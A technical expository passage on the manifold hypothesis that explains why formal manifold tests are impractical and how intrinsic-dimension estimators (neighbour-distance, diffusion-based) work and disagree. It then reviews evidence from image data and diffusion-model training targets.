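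### Why no practical test followed

Even for a surface, with d = 2, these figures give n of about 2 × 10¹¹ examples, before multiplying by an unknown constant. This is an upper bound, so fewer examples may be enough. The number of arithmetic operations is far larger, at exp(C × V/τᵈ × n × ln(1/τ)), where C is a constant and the rest of the exponent is more than 10¹³ here.

Robinson and co-authors also argue, in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, that the test is impossible to use because Fefferman and colleagues never give the values of key constants. The constant C affects what the two answers mean as well as how much data the test needs. Suppose that C were 10, and that someone tested for a surface with V = 1, τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 in three-dimensional space. "No fit" would then mean that no surface with an area of at most 0.1 and a reach of at least 1 fits the data. This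 would be true of any data, because no such surface exists. The smallest closed surface with a reach of at least 1 is a sphere of area 12.6. "Fit" would require a surface with an area of at most 10 and a mean squared distance of at most 0.1. If the data filled a solid ball of radius 1 evenly, a sphere of radius 0.75 would qualify, with an area of 7.1 and a mean squared distance of 0.0375, so both answers would be true even though the data lie on no surface.

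Unknown constants also limit the usefulness of related formulas. Koulakis and Seibold compared two bounds on the error of fitted manifolds with measured errors, partly on computer-generated images. They had to choose the constants afterwards so that the bounds enclosed the measurements, so they could check how fast the error fell as examples were added, but not its size. Lerario and colleagues prove that an algorithm for testing their variety hypothesis exists, but they do not construct one, and their unspecified constants also depend on the ambient dimension.

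Methods that can be run in practice give weaker guarantees or require more from the data. Medina and colleagues sort the points by estimated local dimension, fit flat pieces to each group and check whether the points lie farther from these pieces than expected. They tested this on a sphere with a line and on a laser scan of the Golden Gate Bridge, both in three dimensions. Choi's method requires at least two noisy measurements of every example, from which it estimates the noise. It then either certifies a nearby smooth manifold, with a stated reach and distance, or abstains, which does not rule out a suitable manifold. To cover the entire support, the method also requires a guarantee from outside the data that no part of the support has too little probability, the same problem as with the short side branch.

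Robinson and co-authors test the hypothesis at a point, for an assumed reach, by counting the point's neighbours within balls of growing radius. Passing the test is uninformative. Failing it means either that the data have a corner, crossing or similar irregularity near the point, or that they bend more sharply than the assumed reach allows. Finite data cannot always distinguish these explanations. For example, points scattered along the crossed lines xy = 0 look the same as points scattered along the smooth curve xy = 0.00005 unless some fall within a few hundredths of the origin.

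## Intrinsic dimension and how it is estimated

Suppose you draw a small ball around a data point and then double its radius. If the data lie evenly along a line, the larger ball holds twice as much probability as the smaller one. On a surface it holds four times as much, and in a solid block eight times. The probability grows as the radius to the power 1, 2 or 3, and this exponent is the intrinsic dimension. You can find it from distances alone, without charts or tangent directions.

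### Pointwise dimension

The formal version is the pointwise dimension, which Lai-Sang Young introduced in 1982. For a distribution μ and a ball B(x, r) of radius r around the point x, it is

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r goes to 0.

If the probability in the ball is c × rᵈ, the fraction equals d + log c / log r. The second term vanishes as r shrinks, because log r goes to minus infinity, so the constant c, which reflects how densely the data lie around x, does not affect the limit. The pointwise dimension can differ from point to point, so it also suits data on several manifolds of different dimensions.

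Nobody can observe this limit in a finite sample, because a ball smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour contains only its own centre. Every estimator therefore measures the growth at a larger radius and assumes that it continues unchanged down to zero.

### Estimates from neighbour distances

The most widely used estimator comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004). Let T_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour. The estimator assumes that the data are spread evenly over a flat d-dimensional patch out to the k-th neighbour. Each of the k − 1 closer neighbours is then equally likely to be anywhere in the d-dimensional ball of radius T_k around x, so it lies within distance uT_k of x with probability uᵈ, for u between 0 and 1.

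Now take the natural logarithm of T_k/T for one of these closer neighbours. It exceeds t when the neighbour lies within a fraction e⁻ᵗ of the radius, which has probability e⁻ᵈᵗ. This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/d. The average of the k − 1 logarithms therefore estimates 1/d, and its reciprocal estimates d:

d̂(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) × Σ log(T_k/T_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

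The formula includes neither the density nor the ambient dimension. If a point's three nearest neighbours are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3 away, the logarithms are log(1.3/1.0) = 0.262 and log(1.3/1.2) = 0.080. Their average is 0.171, and the estimate is the reciprocal, about 5.8. Distances of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.3 would give an estimate of about 1.0. Nearly equal distances indicate a high dimension, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

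Three neighbours are too few for a reliable estimate. Levina and Bickel note that dividing by k − 2 instead of k − 1 removes a bias, which in this example halves the estimate to 2.9. With that correction, the standard deviation of the estimate at a single point is about d/√(k − 3), which is infinite for k = 3 and still 1.2 for k = 20 and d = 5. They therefore average over all sample points and over values of k from 10 to 20. On 1,000 points from a Swiss roll, this gives an estimate of 2.1, with a standard deviation of 0.02 from sample to sample.

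Using more neighbours makes the estimate steadier, but it also widens the patch that must be flat and evenly filled. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, which uses only two neighbours per point. With k = 2, the ratio T₂/T₁ exceeds m with probability m⁻ᵈ. Taking logarithms gives a straight line through the origin with slope d, in which minus the logarithm of the share of points whose ratio exceeds m equals d × log m. TwoNN computes the ratio for every point, plots this relation and reads d from the slope. For instance, if half of the points have a second neighbour at least 15% farther away than the first, the dimension is about 5.

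TwoNN estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a two-dimensional Swiss roll. For a 20-dimensional distribution with many outliers, it estimated only 6.05, because a few very large ratios tilted the fitted line. Discarding the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and Facco and colleagues made this trimming a standard step.

### Estimates from diffusion models

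Diffusion models offer another way to estimate intrinsic dimension. In learning to remove noise, a diffusion model also learns the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data. The score points in the direction in which that density rises fastest.

Suppose data lie evenly along a horizontal line in the plane, and we add noise with standard deviation σ. At height h above the line, the density is proportional to exp(−h²/2σ²), so the score is −h/σ² and points straight at the line. If the data are denser in some places along the line, the score also has a horizontal part, but this stays about the same size as σ shrinks. A noisy point is typically about σ from the line, so the vertical part is about 1/σ in size. At σ = 0.01, that is 100, compared with perhaps 1 for the horizontal part. *Provably Learning Diffusion Models under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) derives the same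 split for curved manifolds, where the part normal to the manifold grows without limit as the noise shrinks and the rest stays bounded.

Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, estimate the intrinsic dimension d from a diffusion model's score. They take a data point, make 4D noisy copies of it, where D is the ambient dimension, and compute the score at each copy. The singular values of these score vectors measure how far the vectors extend in each of D perpendicular directions. The vectors extend far in the D − d directions normal to the manifold and hardly at all in the d tangent directions, so the singular values drop sharply after the first D − d. Subtracting the number of large singular values from D gives d.

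For spheres of dimension 10 and 50 in a 100-dimensional space, the method gave 11 and 51. Stanczuk and colleagues also tried it on a curve that winds through all 100 dimensions, with coordinates sin t, sin 2t, ..., sin 100t. The method correctly returned 1, whereas an estimator that fits a flat subspace returned 98.

The method has two main sources of error. The network only approximates the score, and if the noise is too large, the manifold curves over the region the copies cover, so the normal directions differ from one copy to the next. The method also takes a lot of computation. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, using 4D copies means running the network 12,288 times to estimate the dimension at one point.

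*A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues, 2025) estimates the dimension from the network's training loss, which takes less computation. The network receives a data point plus σ times a random vector ε, each of whose D components has variance 1, and predicts ε. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. Noise in a normal direction pushes the point off the manifold, so a good network can predict it almost exactly. Noise in a tangent direction moves the point to another place on the manifold, where it looks like an ordinary data point. The network can do no better than predict zero for that noise, which gives a squared error of 1 on average. The average total loss is therefore d, the number of tangent directions.

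Yeats and colleagues proved that the average loss is at least

d + (D − d) × s²/(σ² + s²),

where s is the thickness of the data in the normal directions, and σ is small compared with the scale on which the manifold bends or its density changes. At zero thickness, an ideal network's loss is exactly d. Even a little thickness matters when D is large. With D = 3,072 and d = 20, a thickness of one tenth of σ adds about 30, so the loss would suggest a dimension of 50. With s equal to σ, it would suggest more than 1,500.

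Imperfect training also raises the loss, while memorisation lowers it. At low noise, a network that had memorised its training examples could tell which one it had been given and predict ε almost perfectly, so its loss at those examples would be close to 0. In a sense this is correct, since a finite set of points has dimension 0. The estimate is useful only because networks interpolate between their examples.

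Yeats and colleagues tested the loss on five artificial shapes, with 2,000 points each and only eight noisy copies per point. With the better of two network designs and the largest of three noise levels, the average error was 3.2 dimensions, compared with about 20 for the Levina–Bickel estimator. Most of that gap comes from one 128-dimensional shape, on which the Levina–Bickel estimate was off by about 80 and the loss-based estimate by less than 5. On a 32-dimensional torus, the Levina–Bickel estimate was off by a little over 3, while the loss-based estimate was off by 4 to 29, depending on the network and the noise level. Users of such methods have to choose a network and a noise level instead of a number of neighbours, and this choice matters just as much.

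### How far the estimators disagree

*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* applied eight methods to three standard data sets: the 698 rendered face pictures from the Isomap experiment, 6,742 images of the handwritten digit 1, and 6,240 recordings of spoken letters, each described by 616 numbers. None of the eight methods uses a diffusion model. The table gives the results, and its column headings give the dimension usually assumed for each data set.

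| Estimator | Faces (3) | Digit 1 (8–11) | Spoken letters (16–22) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TwoNN | 3.49 | 12.98 | 9.11 |
| DANCo | 4.00 | 9.98 | 19.00 |
| Wasserstein | 4.13 | 9.49 | 13.38 |
| Levina–Bickel | 4.34 | 8.97 | 14.29 |
| TLE | 4.70 | 7.92 | 12.58 |
| MADA | 5.86 | 8.67 | 13.63 |
| Local PCA | 10.05 | 15.41 | 34.44 |
| CA-PCA | 25.71 | 84.66 | 54.22 |

TLE and MADA are variations on the neighbour-distance idea. DANCo also uses the angles between neighbours and compares the results with simulated data of known dimension. The Wasserstein estimator measures how quickly the Wasserstein distance between two random subsamples shrinks as the subsamples grow.

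The two highest estimates in every column come from methods based on principal component analysis (PCA). Local PCA takes a point's neighbours, measures how much they vary in each direction and counts the directions whose variance is at least 5% of the largest. CA-PCA adds a correction for curvature. Both were among the most accurate methods on artificial shapes, which lay in spaces of at most 40 dimensions. The images have 784 dimensions or more, and the survey suggests that tiny variances in so many directions add up and distort the count.

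The other six methods agree better, but no constant correction would reconcile them, because TwoNN gives the lowest estimate for the faces and the letters and the highest of the six for the digit. Only DANCo's estimates fit the assumed range for both the digit and the letters, but they come from earlier studies that used a modified version. The survey's own runs of DANCo often gave estimates close to the ambient dimension.

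The assumed dimensions are also a weak standard for judging a method. Only the faces' dimension of 3 follows from how the pictures were made. The range for the digit comes from earlier estimates, so a method whose estimate falls within it agrees with older methods, but they could all be wrong.

Even the figure of 3 dimensions for the faces has been disputed. Levina and Bickel estimated 4.3 and considered a value of about 4 reasonable, because the pictures are flat projections of a solid head and representing all the poses takes more than one basic picture. But this only explains why the pictures do not fit in a three-dimensional flat subspace. The curved manifold they lie on still has three dimensions, and the excess is more likely estimator error on 698 examples.

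The survey recommends CA-PCA and TwoNN as defaults, with DANCo as a third estimator when the two differ substantially. It also warns that CA-PCA may overestimate when a manifold curves through a space of many dimensions, as is usual for images. On all three real data sets, CA-PCA's estimate is roughly six or seven times TwoNN's, and DANCo is hard to run on such data. For images, it would be safer to use several neighbour-based methods and treat the spread of their estimates as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

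### Why high dimensions are underestimated

Neighbour-based estimates tend to be too low, and the error grows with the true dimension. In the survey's tests with 500 points spread evenly over a sphere, the Levina–Bickel method gave 4.8 for a sphere of dimension 5, 8.3 for dimension 10 and 13.5 for dimension 20. TwoNN gave 15.9 for dimension 20.

This happens because even the nearest neighbours are far away in high dimensions. On a sphere of dimension 20 and radius 1, a ball of radius 1 around one of the 500 points contains only about four of the others. A ball that large reaches far around the sphere, where there is less room than in flat space, so the probability inside it grows roughly as the 15th power of the radius. The exponent approaches 20 only for much smaller balls, which contain no other points. Edges have a similar effect, because a ball that extends beyond the data gains fewer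 points as it grows.

More data help very slowly. In a flat 20-dimensional region, bringing the nearest neighbour ten times closer takes 10²⁰ times as many points.

Some researchers calibrate the estimator by running it on simulated data of known dimension and correcting for the error they find. Levina and Bickel objected that the error depends on how the data are distributed, so every distribution would need its own correction. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026) partly answer this objection in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*. Their estimator, L2N2, averages a double logarithm of neighbour-distance ratios. They proved that this average converges to log d plus a known constant for any distribution on a smooth manifold whose density is bounded above and away from zero.

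This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. For real sample sizes, Ong and colleagues fit the correction to simulated Gaussian data, and they acknowledge that other distributions may give different values. They also choose which dimensions to simulate, 1 to 20 for artificial shapes and 10 to 40 for most real data sets, so the correction already depends on a guess about the dimension being estimated.

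Because of the bias, papers often describe their estimates as lower bounds on the true dimension. These bounds can fail when the data are noisy, because noise adds directions and raises the estimate. In the survey's tests with noise, TwoNN's estimates for some high-dimensional shapes went from too low to too high as the sample grew.

### Dimension through the layers of a network

If the error were consistent, one could still compare estimates with each other. Many researchers compare estimates across the layers of a neural network. They feed a data set through the network, record the coordinates that each layer gives to the examples, and estimate the dimension at each layer. The estimates usually rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones, and researchers often read this as a sign that the network is forming abstractions.

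Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, proved that the true dimension cannot rise in this way. They assume that each layer is Lipschitz, meaning that for some number L, the layer never increases the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of L. Suppose such a layer sends x to y. It sends every point within ρ of x to a point within Lρ of y, so the ball of radius Lρ around y holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius ρ around x. If the probability in the ball around x shrinks as ρᵈ, the probability in the ball around y cannot shrink any faster, since the factor L only changes the constant. The pointwise dimension at y is therefore at most d.

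Most standard components of neural networks are Lipschitz. Self-attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, is not Lipschitz in general, but it is when its inputs are bounded, so the theorem applies in that case. The theorem also covers data on several separate manifolds.

For language models, Schulte and Rügamer show that the true intrinsic dimension is 0 at every layer, as it is for the text itself, because each possible prompt gives only one point per layer. Yet when they ran 10,000 prompts through three models, the estimates were well above 0 and rose in the early layers.

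They traced the rise to the distances between neighbours. In the early layers, the representations of different prompts move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. If two neighbours at distances 1.0 and 1.2 move to 2.0 and 2.2, the ratio of their distances falls from 1.2 to 1.1. The two-neighbour estimate for that point is the reciprocal of the ratio's logarithm, so it rises from 5.5 to 10.5. The number of coordinates cannot explain the rise, because it stays at 4,096 throughout each of these models.

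Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the published patterns do not track the true dimension, even in relative terms. They don't dismiss the patterns, which recur across many independently trained networks. The estimates rise and fall with an entropy measure of how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, and Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the patterns reflect this spread. They recommend reporting entropy alongside dimension and, as a minimum test for new estimators, checking that the estimate does not increase from layer to layer.

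An estimate can rise while the true dimension stays the same. Suppose 100 points lie evenly in a strip of length 1 and width 0.001. Neighbours are about 0.01 apart, ten times the width, so a neighbour-based method returns about 1. A layer that stretches the width by 1,000 is Lipschitz and turns the strip into a square, for which the method returns about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both cases. The method fails the proposed test, and its estimate for the strip was indeed wrong. But the change from 1 to 2 also reflects a real difference, since the layer has made a negligible direction as important as the other one. The theorem concerns infinitely small balls, while estimates describe balls large enough to hold neighbours, so it is a mistake to interpret an estimate as the dimension in the theorem.

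### What an estimate is good for

A biased estimate can still rule out some possibilities. By the same calculation as for the 20-dimensional sphere, 10,000 points spread evenly over a 1,000-dimensional sphere would give a neighbour-based estimate of about 200. That is far too low, but still far above 20, so an estimate of 20 from 10,000 examples is strong evidence that the data do not spread evenly in a thousand directions. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues note that all published estimates for images are orders of magnitude below the ambient dimension, and count this as explicit evidence for the manifold hypothesis.

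The same estimate can come from either a 20-dimensional manifold or a cloud that extends far in 20 directions and a little in a thousand others. It also does not show that the data form a manifold. The letter Y, for example, has pointwise dimension 1 everywhere, including at the junction, where it is not a manifold.

Estimates also help in planning how much data to collect. If the probability within distance r of a typical point grows as rᵈ, halving the distance from a new example to its nearest neighbour takes about 2ᵈ times as many examples. Neighbour-based methods measure this growth at the distances found in the data, which are the ones that matter here. The exponent may rise as the examples get closer together, and then even more will be needed. Disagreement between methods makes a large difference to this calculation. For the digit 1, an estimate of 8 implies 256 times as many examples,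 and an estimate of 13 implies about 8,000 times as many.

A rough estimate of intrinsic dimension can be enough for choosing the size of a compressed representation, because a user can try a few values on either side and compare the results. Methods such as Isomap require the user to choose how many coordinates to keep. Keeping too few merges distinct features, while keeping too many adds noise to the layout. Some anomaly detectors also use the dimension around a single point to help judge whether that point is anomalous.

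Estimates of intrinsic dimension can be compared between data sets only when the method, the number of examples and the number of neighbours are the same, and even then noise or uneven density can cause a difference. Running the estimator on simulated data of known dimension, with the same sample size, is a useful check. If the estimates for simulated data of dimensions 10 and 15 overlap, a gap of that size between two real data sets is weak evidence that their dimensions differ.

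## Evidence from images

Dimension estimates are most reliable when the ambient dimension is small and there are many examples. Tiny patches cut from photographs meet both conditions and provide the clearest case of a curved surface in natural data. The dimension of whole photographs is much harder to estimate, and the results depend heavily on the method and scale.

### Nine pixels at a time

Carlsson, Ishkhanov and colleagues (2008), in *On the Local Behavior of Spaces of Natural Images*, studied patches of 3 by 3 pixels from photographs. They kept only high-contrast patches, because nearly uniform ones are so common that they would dominate the data. Each patch is a point in nine dimensions, or seven if one ignores its overall brightness and contrast. The densest part of the data lies near a Klein bottle, a closed two-dimensional surface with no inside that fits into three-dimensional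 space only if it passes through itself.

The two dimensions are easy to interpret. A typical patch in this dense region shows an edge, with dark on one side and light on the other, or a thin line, with dark on both sides and light in the middle (or the reverse). One coordinate gives the angle at which the edge or line runs, and the other gives the patch's place in the gradual passage from edges to lines. In a formula, the brightness at position (x, y) is

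c × u² + d × u, with u = ax + by, a² + b² = 1 and c² + d² = 1.

The pair (a, b) sets the direction, and the pair (c, d) sets the mixture of line (u²) and edge (u). Each pair can be described by an angle, and two independent angles give a torus, the surface of a ring. Reversing the direction turns u into −u, which leaves the line part unchanged and flips the edge part, so the patch with direction (−a, −b) and mixture (c, d) is the same as the patch with direction (a, b) and mixture (c, −d). Gluing together the points on the torus that represent the same patch produces a Klein bottle. Carlsson and colleagues checked this prediction against the data with software that counts the loops and cavities in a cloud of points.

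Few other studies identify a particular curved manifold in photographs. But the Klein bottle describes only the most common high-contrast patches. Less common patches are also normal, and a detector that treated the Klein bottle as the whole data manifold would flag them. The Klein bottle also does not describe how neighbouring patches fit together. A photograph of one million pixels contains more than 100,000 separate patches of this size, and the dimension of the manifold of whole photographs depends on how strongly the patches constrain one another.

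### Dimension estimates for whole photographs

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, used the Levina–Bickel estimator, with between 3 and 20 neighbours per image, to estimate the intrinsic dimension of standard image collections. The estimates ran from 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 numbers per image), from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, 3,072 numbers per image), and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet (150,528 numbers per image).

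Nobody knows the true dimension of these collections, so Pope and colleagues tested the estimator on images whose dimension they could limit. They used BigGAN, a network that turns 128 random numbers into an image, and fixed most of those numbers at zero. The dimension of the images is then at most the number of inputs left free, because the network cannot raise the dimension of its input. The table gives the estimates for 10,000 generated images of basenji dogs.

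| Free entries | 2 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate, 3 neighbours | 1.1 | 6.1 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Estimate, 20 neighbours | 2.2 | 11.8 | 19.0 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 31.3 |

For small dimensions the estimates are roughly right, though 11.8 is too high for pictures with only eight free entries. Beyond 64 entries the estimates stop rising. The estimator could have reached its limit, or the generator could be making little use of the extra entries, in which case the pictures really have fewer dimensions than entries.

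Another of their experiments distinguishes between the two explanations because the true dimension has a known lower limit. Pope and colleagues added noise that varied independently in 256 directions to CIFAR-10 pictures, so the noisy pictures had a dimension of at least 256. The estimate rose only from 13 to 20 with three neighbours and from 21 to 28 with five. With 2,560 noise directions, the estimates ranged from 136 to 197. An estimate of 43 for ImageNet is therefore compatible with a true dimension of several hundred, but it is still evidence against photographs spreading evenly in thousands of directions.

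Other estimators gave widely different results for the same data. For CIFAR-10, Pope and colleagues estimated 21 dimensions with the Levina–Bickel method and five neighbours, and 7, 11 and 96 with three other methods. The two-neighbour method even gave a higher estimate for the handwritten digits than for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of a hundred kinds of object. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-model estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, roughly ten times the neighbour-based figures.

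Simple preprocessing can also change the estimate. In *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026), two versions of a neighbour-based method estimated the dimension of ImageNet's koala photographs at 24.9 and 45.0. After the contrast was evened out, the estimates rose to 72.2 and 70.0. Evening out contrast is a smooth operation that discards information, so it cannot have raised the true dimension.

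Still, these methods do not always produce low estimates. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) compared real photographs of scenes such as bedrooms with pictures that CLIP, a network that matches images to captions, confidently assigned to the same captions, though people would not have given most of them those captions. Each picture consisted of 150,528 numbers. The two-neighbour estimate of dimension was about 45 for the photographs and at least 3,450 for the other pictures. The photographs are therefore far more constrained than the other pictures, whatever their true dimension.

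Pope and colleagues also tested whether the dimension affects learning. Networks needed more examples to tell two dog breeds apart when the generated pictures had more free entries. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels a side made little difference, but this is less surprising than it sounds, because they enlarged them by repeating pixels, which adds no information. The first result is more useful because they set the number of free entries themselves instead of estimating it.

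### One model per class

Each of these figures is a single dimension for a whole collection. Brown and colleagues tested whether image collections consist of separate pieces with different dimensions. Their test relies on a limitation of common image generators, which pass random numbers through a continuous network. If the random numbers come from one connected region, the pictures also form one connected set, so the generator cannot reproduce data in separate pieces without also producing images that lie between the pieces.

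Brown and colleagues therefore trained one generator on a whole collection, and then one generator per class with the same total computation and memory. The separate generators had more parameters in total, so as a control they also trained separate generators on randomly chosen groups of pictures. They compared the generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated pictures differ from real ones in the statistics of a trained network's features, so a lower score is better.

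| Data set | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| FMNIST (clothing) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

On three of the five collections, grouping by class helped and grouping at random hurt, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On the house numbers, the difference between one generator and one per class was smaller than the standard errors of 12 to 15 points, and the random groups scored best. On CIFAR-100, one generator per class did much worse. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the small number of pictures in each class, but their evidence is mixed. Groups found by a clustering algorithm beat the single generator, with a score of 134.3. They also cite the success of a single generator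 that receives the class as an extra input, but in their results it scored 206.0, much worse than the plain generator.

These results are consistent with a data manifold made of separate pieces. They are also consistent with pieces joined by thin, rarely populated bridges, because continuous networks handle those poorly too, and a finite sample cannot distinguish an empty gap from a nearly empty one. Brown and colleagues allow that some classes may touch, such as handwritten 1s and 7s.

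They then estimated the dimension of each class separately, and the estimates varied widely within every collection except the house numbers. On CIFAR-100, classes with higher estimates were harder to classify, but the correlation was only about −0.25, so dimension accounted for about 6% of the variation in accuracy. In a calibration test, pictures of golden retrievers from a BigGAN with 120 inputs had an estimated dimension of 22, and pictures from the same network with a single free input had an estimate of 3. These estimates are in the right order, but the second is too high and the first may well be too low. The evidence that classes differ in dimension is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they differ.

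The dimension can also vary within a class. A picture of a koala in dense foliage can change in many more ways than a picture of a koala against a clear sky.

### A dimension for each picture and each scale

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, measured this variation picture by picture. They trained a network to compute the probability density of a noisy picture at any noise level, using ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels, or 4,096 numbers each. The network learned how the density changes with the picture, as in an ordinary diffusion model, and also how it changes with the noise level. Learning the change with noise level is necessary for comparing the densities of clusters of pictures that are far apart at low noise. These clusters merge at high noise, so the density can be followed from one cluster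 up to high noise and back down to another. At very high noise the density is close to a known Gaussian, which fixes its absolute value.

There are good reasons to take the results seriously. The network removed noise about as well as a standard diffusion model, and the average density it gave unseen pictures was comparable to that of the best existing models. Two networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 pictures also gave nearly the same density to each picture. But Guth and colleagues acknowledge that both networks had the same design and could share the same bias. They also have no proof that their training method leads to the true density.

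From the average density, they estimate that there are about 10⁵¹⁸⁰ plausible pictures among the 10⁹⁸⁶⁰ possible ones. This measures how concentrated photographs are, but as with the small cube of side 0.07, we can infer little from it about their dimension.

Among 50,000 test images, the highest probability density was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times the lowest, a factor of roughly 2,750 per pixel. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds had the highest densities, and images full of fine texture had the lowest. Textured images still appear in the collection because there are so many possible ones. The probability of drawing a given kind of image is its density multiplied by the volume such images occupy, and the larger volume of textured images nearly offsets their lower density.

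To measure the dimension around a picture x, Guth and colleagues add noise of variance t to every pixel, which gives a noisy picture y. They then compute the best estimate of x from y, which is the average of all the clean pictures that could have led to y, weighted by how probable each one is. The effective dimension is the average squared error of that estimate, divided by t:

d_eff(x, t) = (1/t) × E ‖x − E[x | y]‖².

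As with the training loss that Yeats and colleagues used, only the directions that lead to other plausible pictures add to the error. Each adds about t, so dividing the error by t gives the number of these directions. Equivalently, one can measure how fast the density falls as the noise grows, because noise lowers the density only in directions that lead away from the data.

Unlike the pointwise dimension, the effective dimension depends on scale. Suppose that data follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1 in ten directions and 0.01 in a hundred others. A direction with standard deviation s contributes s²/(s² + t) on average, where t is the variance of the noise. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the effective dimension is about 11, because the noise is much larger than the variation in the narrow directions. With noise of 0.001, it is about 109. With noise of 100, it is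 close to 0, because the data are nearly a single point at that scale.

At each noise variance from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻², the effective dimensions of photographs took almost every value between 0 and 4,096. A variance of 10⁻² is a standard deviation of 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is clearly visible grain. Pictures with plain backgrounds had low effective dimensions even at fine scales, while densely textured ones had nearly the full 4,096 dimensions even at fairly coarse scales. The result for textured pictures fits the example of the photograph of gravel, since adding grain to gravel gives a picture that could pass for other gravel.

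Guth and colleagues give three caveats:

- **Pixel rounding:** the pictures store brightness in steps of 1/256, so the data carry no information about noise variances much below 10⁻⁵. This may explain an odd dip in the effective dimension near that scale.
- **Smallest noise level:** training stopped at a variance of 10⁻⁹, and below that the results reflect only the design of the network.
- **Positive density everywhere:** by construction, the network gives every possible picture a density above zero. The effective dimension must therefore rise to 4,096 as the noise vanishes, even if real photographs lie exactly on a manifold.

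Because of the last caveat, the study cannot refute the literal version of the hypothesis. The variation in dimension between pictures at variances from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² is a firmer result, because it is based on real data. It counts against the idea that images lie in a single thin layer of constant dimension. Guth and colleagues add that the dimensions they measured are still too high to explain how networks learn from so few examples, and that photographs must have some further regularity.

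These dimensions are in the thousands, while Pope and colleagues estimated a few dozen. Much of the gap comes from measuring at different distances. The nearest neighbour of a photograph in a collection is usually a picture of a different scene, so a neighbour-based estimate describes distances much larger than the change a little grain makes to an image. At those distances, only broad differences between scenes affect the estimate.

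Follow-up work in 2026 has come mainly from overlapping groups. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026), by Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues, extended the method to noise that varies across a picture. It again found a skewed distribution of densities on ImageNet, with a second peak from greyscale pictures. Guth and Simoncelli co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent check. *Blind denoising diffusion models and the blessings of dimensionality* (2026), which Kadkhodaie co-wrote, still treats photographs as lying near a union of low-dimensional manifolds.

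*Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two views. Its proofs assume that image patches lie exactly on a manifold, but it argues that data in a layer around a manifold behave the same way when the noise is much larger than the layer's thickness. This works for plain pictures, but in densely textured ones, noise that large may also obscure much of the picture.

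### Predicting clean images and predicting noise

Since late 2025, image generators have provided another kind of evidence. A diffusion model trains on mixtures z = a × x + (1 − a) × ε, where x is a clean picture, ε is random static and a is between 0 and 1. The network can output the clean picture, the static, or their difference, the velocity v = x − ε. Given z and a, any one of the three determines the other two. For example, x = z + (1 − a) × v.

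In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) found that image quality can depend heavily on whether the network predicts the clean picture, the noise or the velocity. Their network was a transformer that cuts a picture into square patches and represents each patch with 768 numbers in every layer. With patches of 48 numbers, the FID (lower is better) was 3.55 for predicting the clean picture, 3.63 for the noise and 3.46 for the velocity. With patches of 768 numbers, cut from larger pictures, the scores were 8.62, 372.38 and 96.53. Predicting the clean picture still worked with patches of 12,288 numbers, sixteen times the width of the network, and when the first layers reduced each patch of 768 numbers to 16. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* found the same pattern in a generator that produces a picture in one step, with an FID of 9.56 for predicting the clean picture and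 164.89 for a noisy target.

Li and He explain this by the manifold hypothesis. Noise fills all 768 dimensions of a patch, so a network that has to output it must preserve all of it through every layer. Clean patches lie near a low-dimensional manifold, so the network needs to keep only a few coordinates. In a supporting toy experiment, they placed two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and used a network 256 units wide, and only the version that predicted clean data worked.

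The toy experiment shows that a low-dimensional manifold is enough to produce the effect, but not that one is necessary, because photographs might instead fill all 768 dimensions very unevenly. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026) tested this alternative in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*. They found that 90% of the variance lies in 8 of the 768 directions for clean patches and in 668 for the velocity. They then whitened the patches, stretching the low-variance directions until every direction had the same variance. Whitening is smooth and reversible, so it cannot change the dimension of a manifold. Yet the FID for predicting clean patches rose from 10.19 to 132.95, almost as bad as the 139.83 for predicting velocity in the original pixels.

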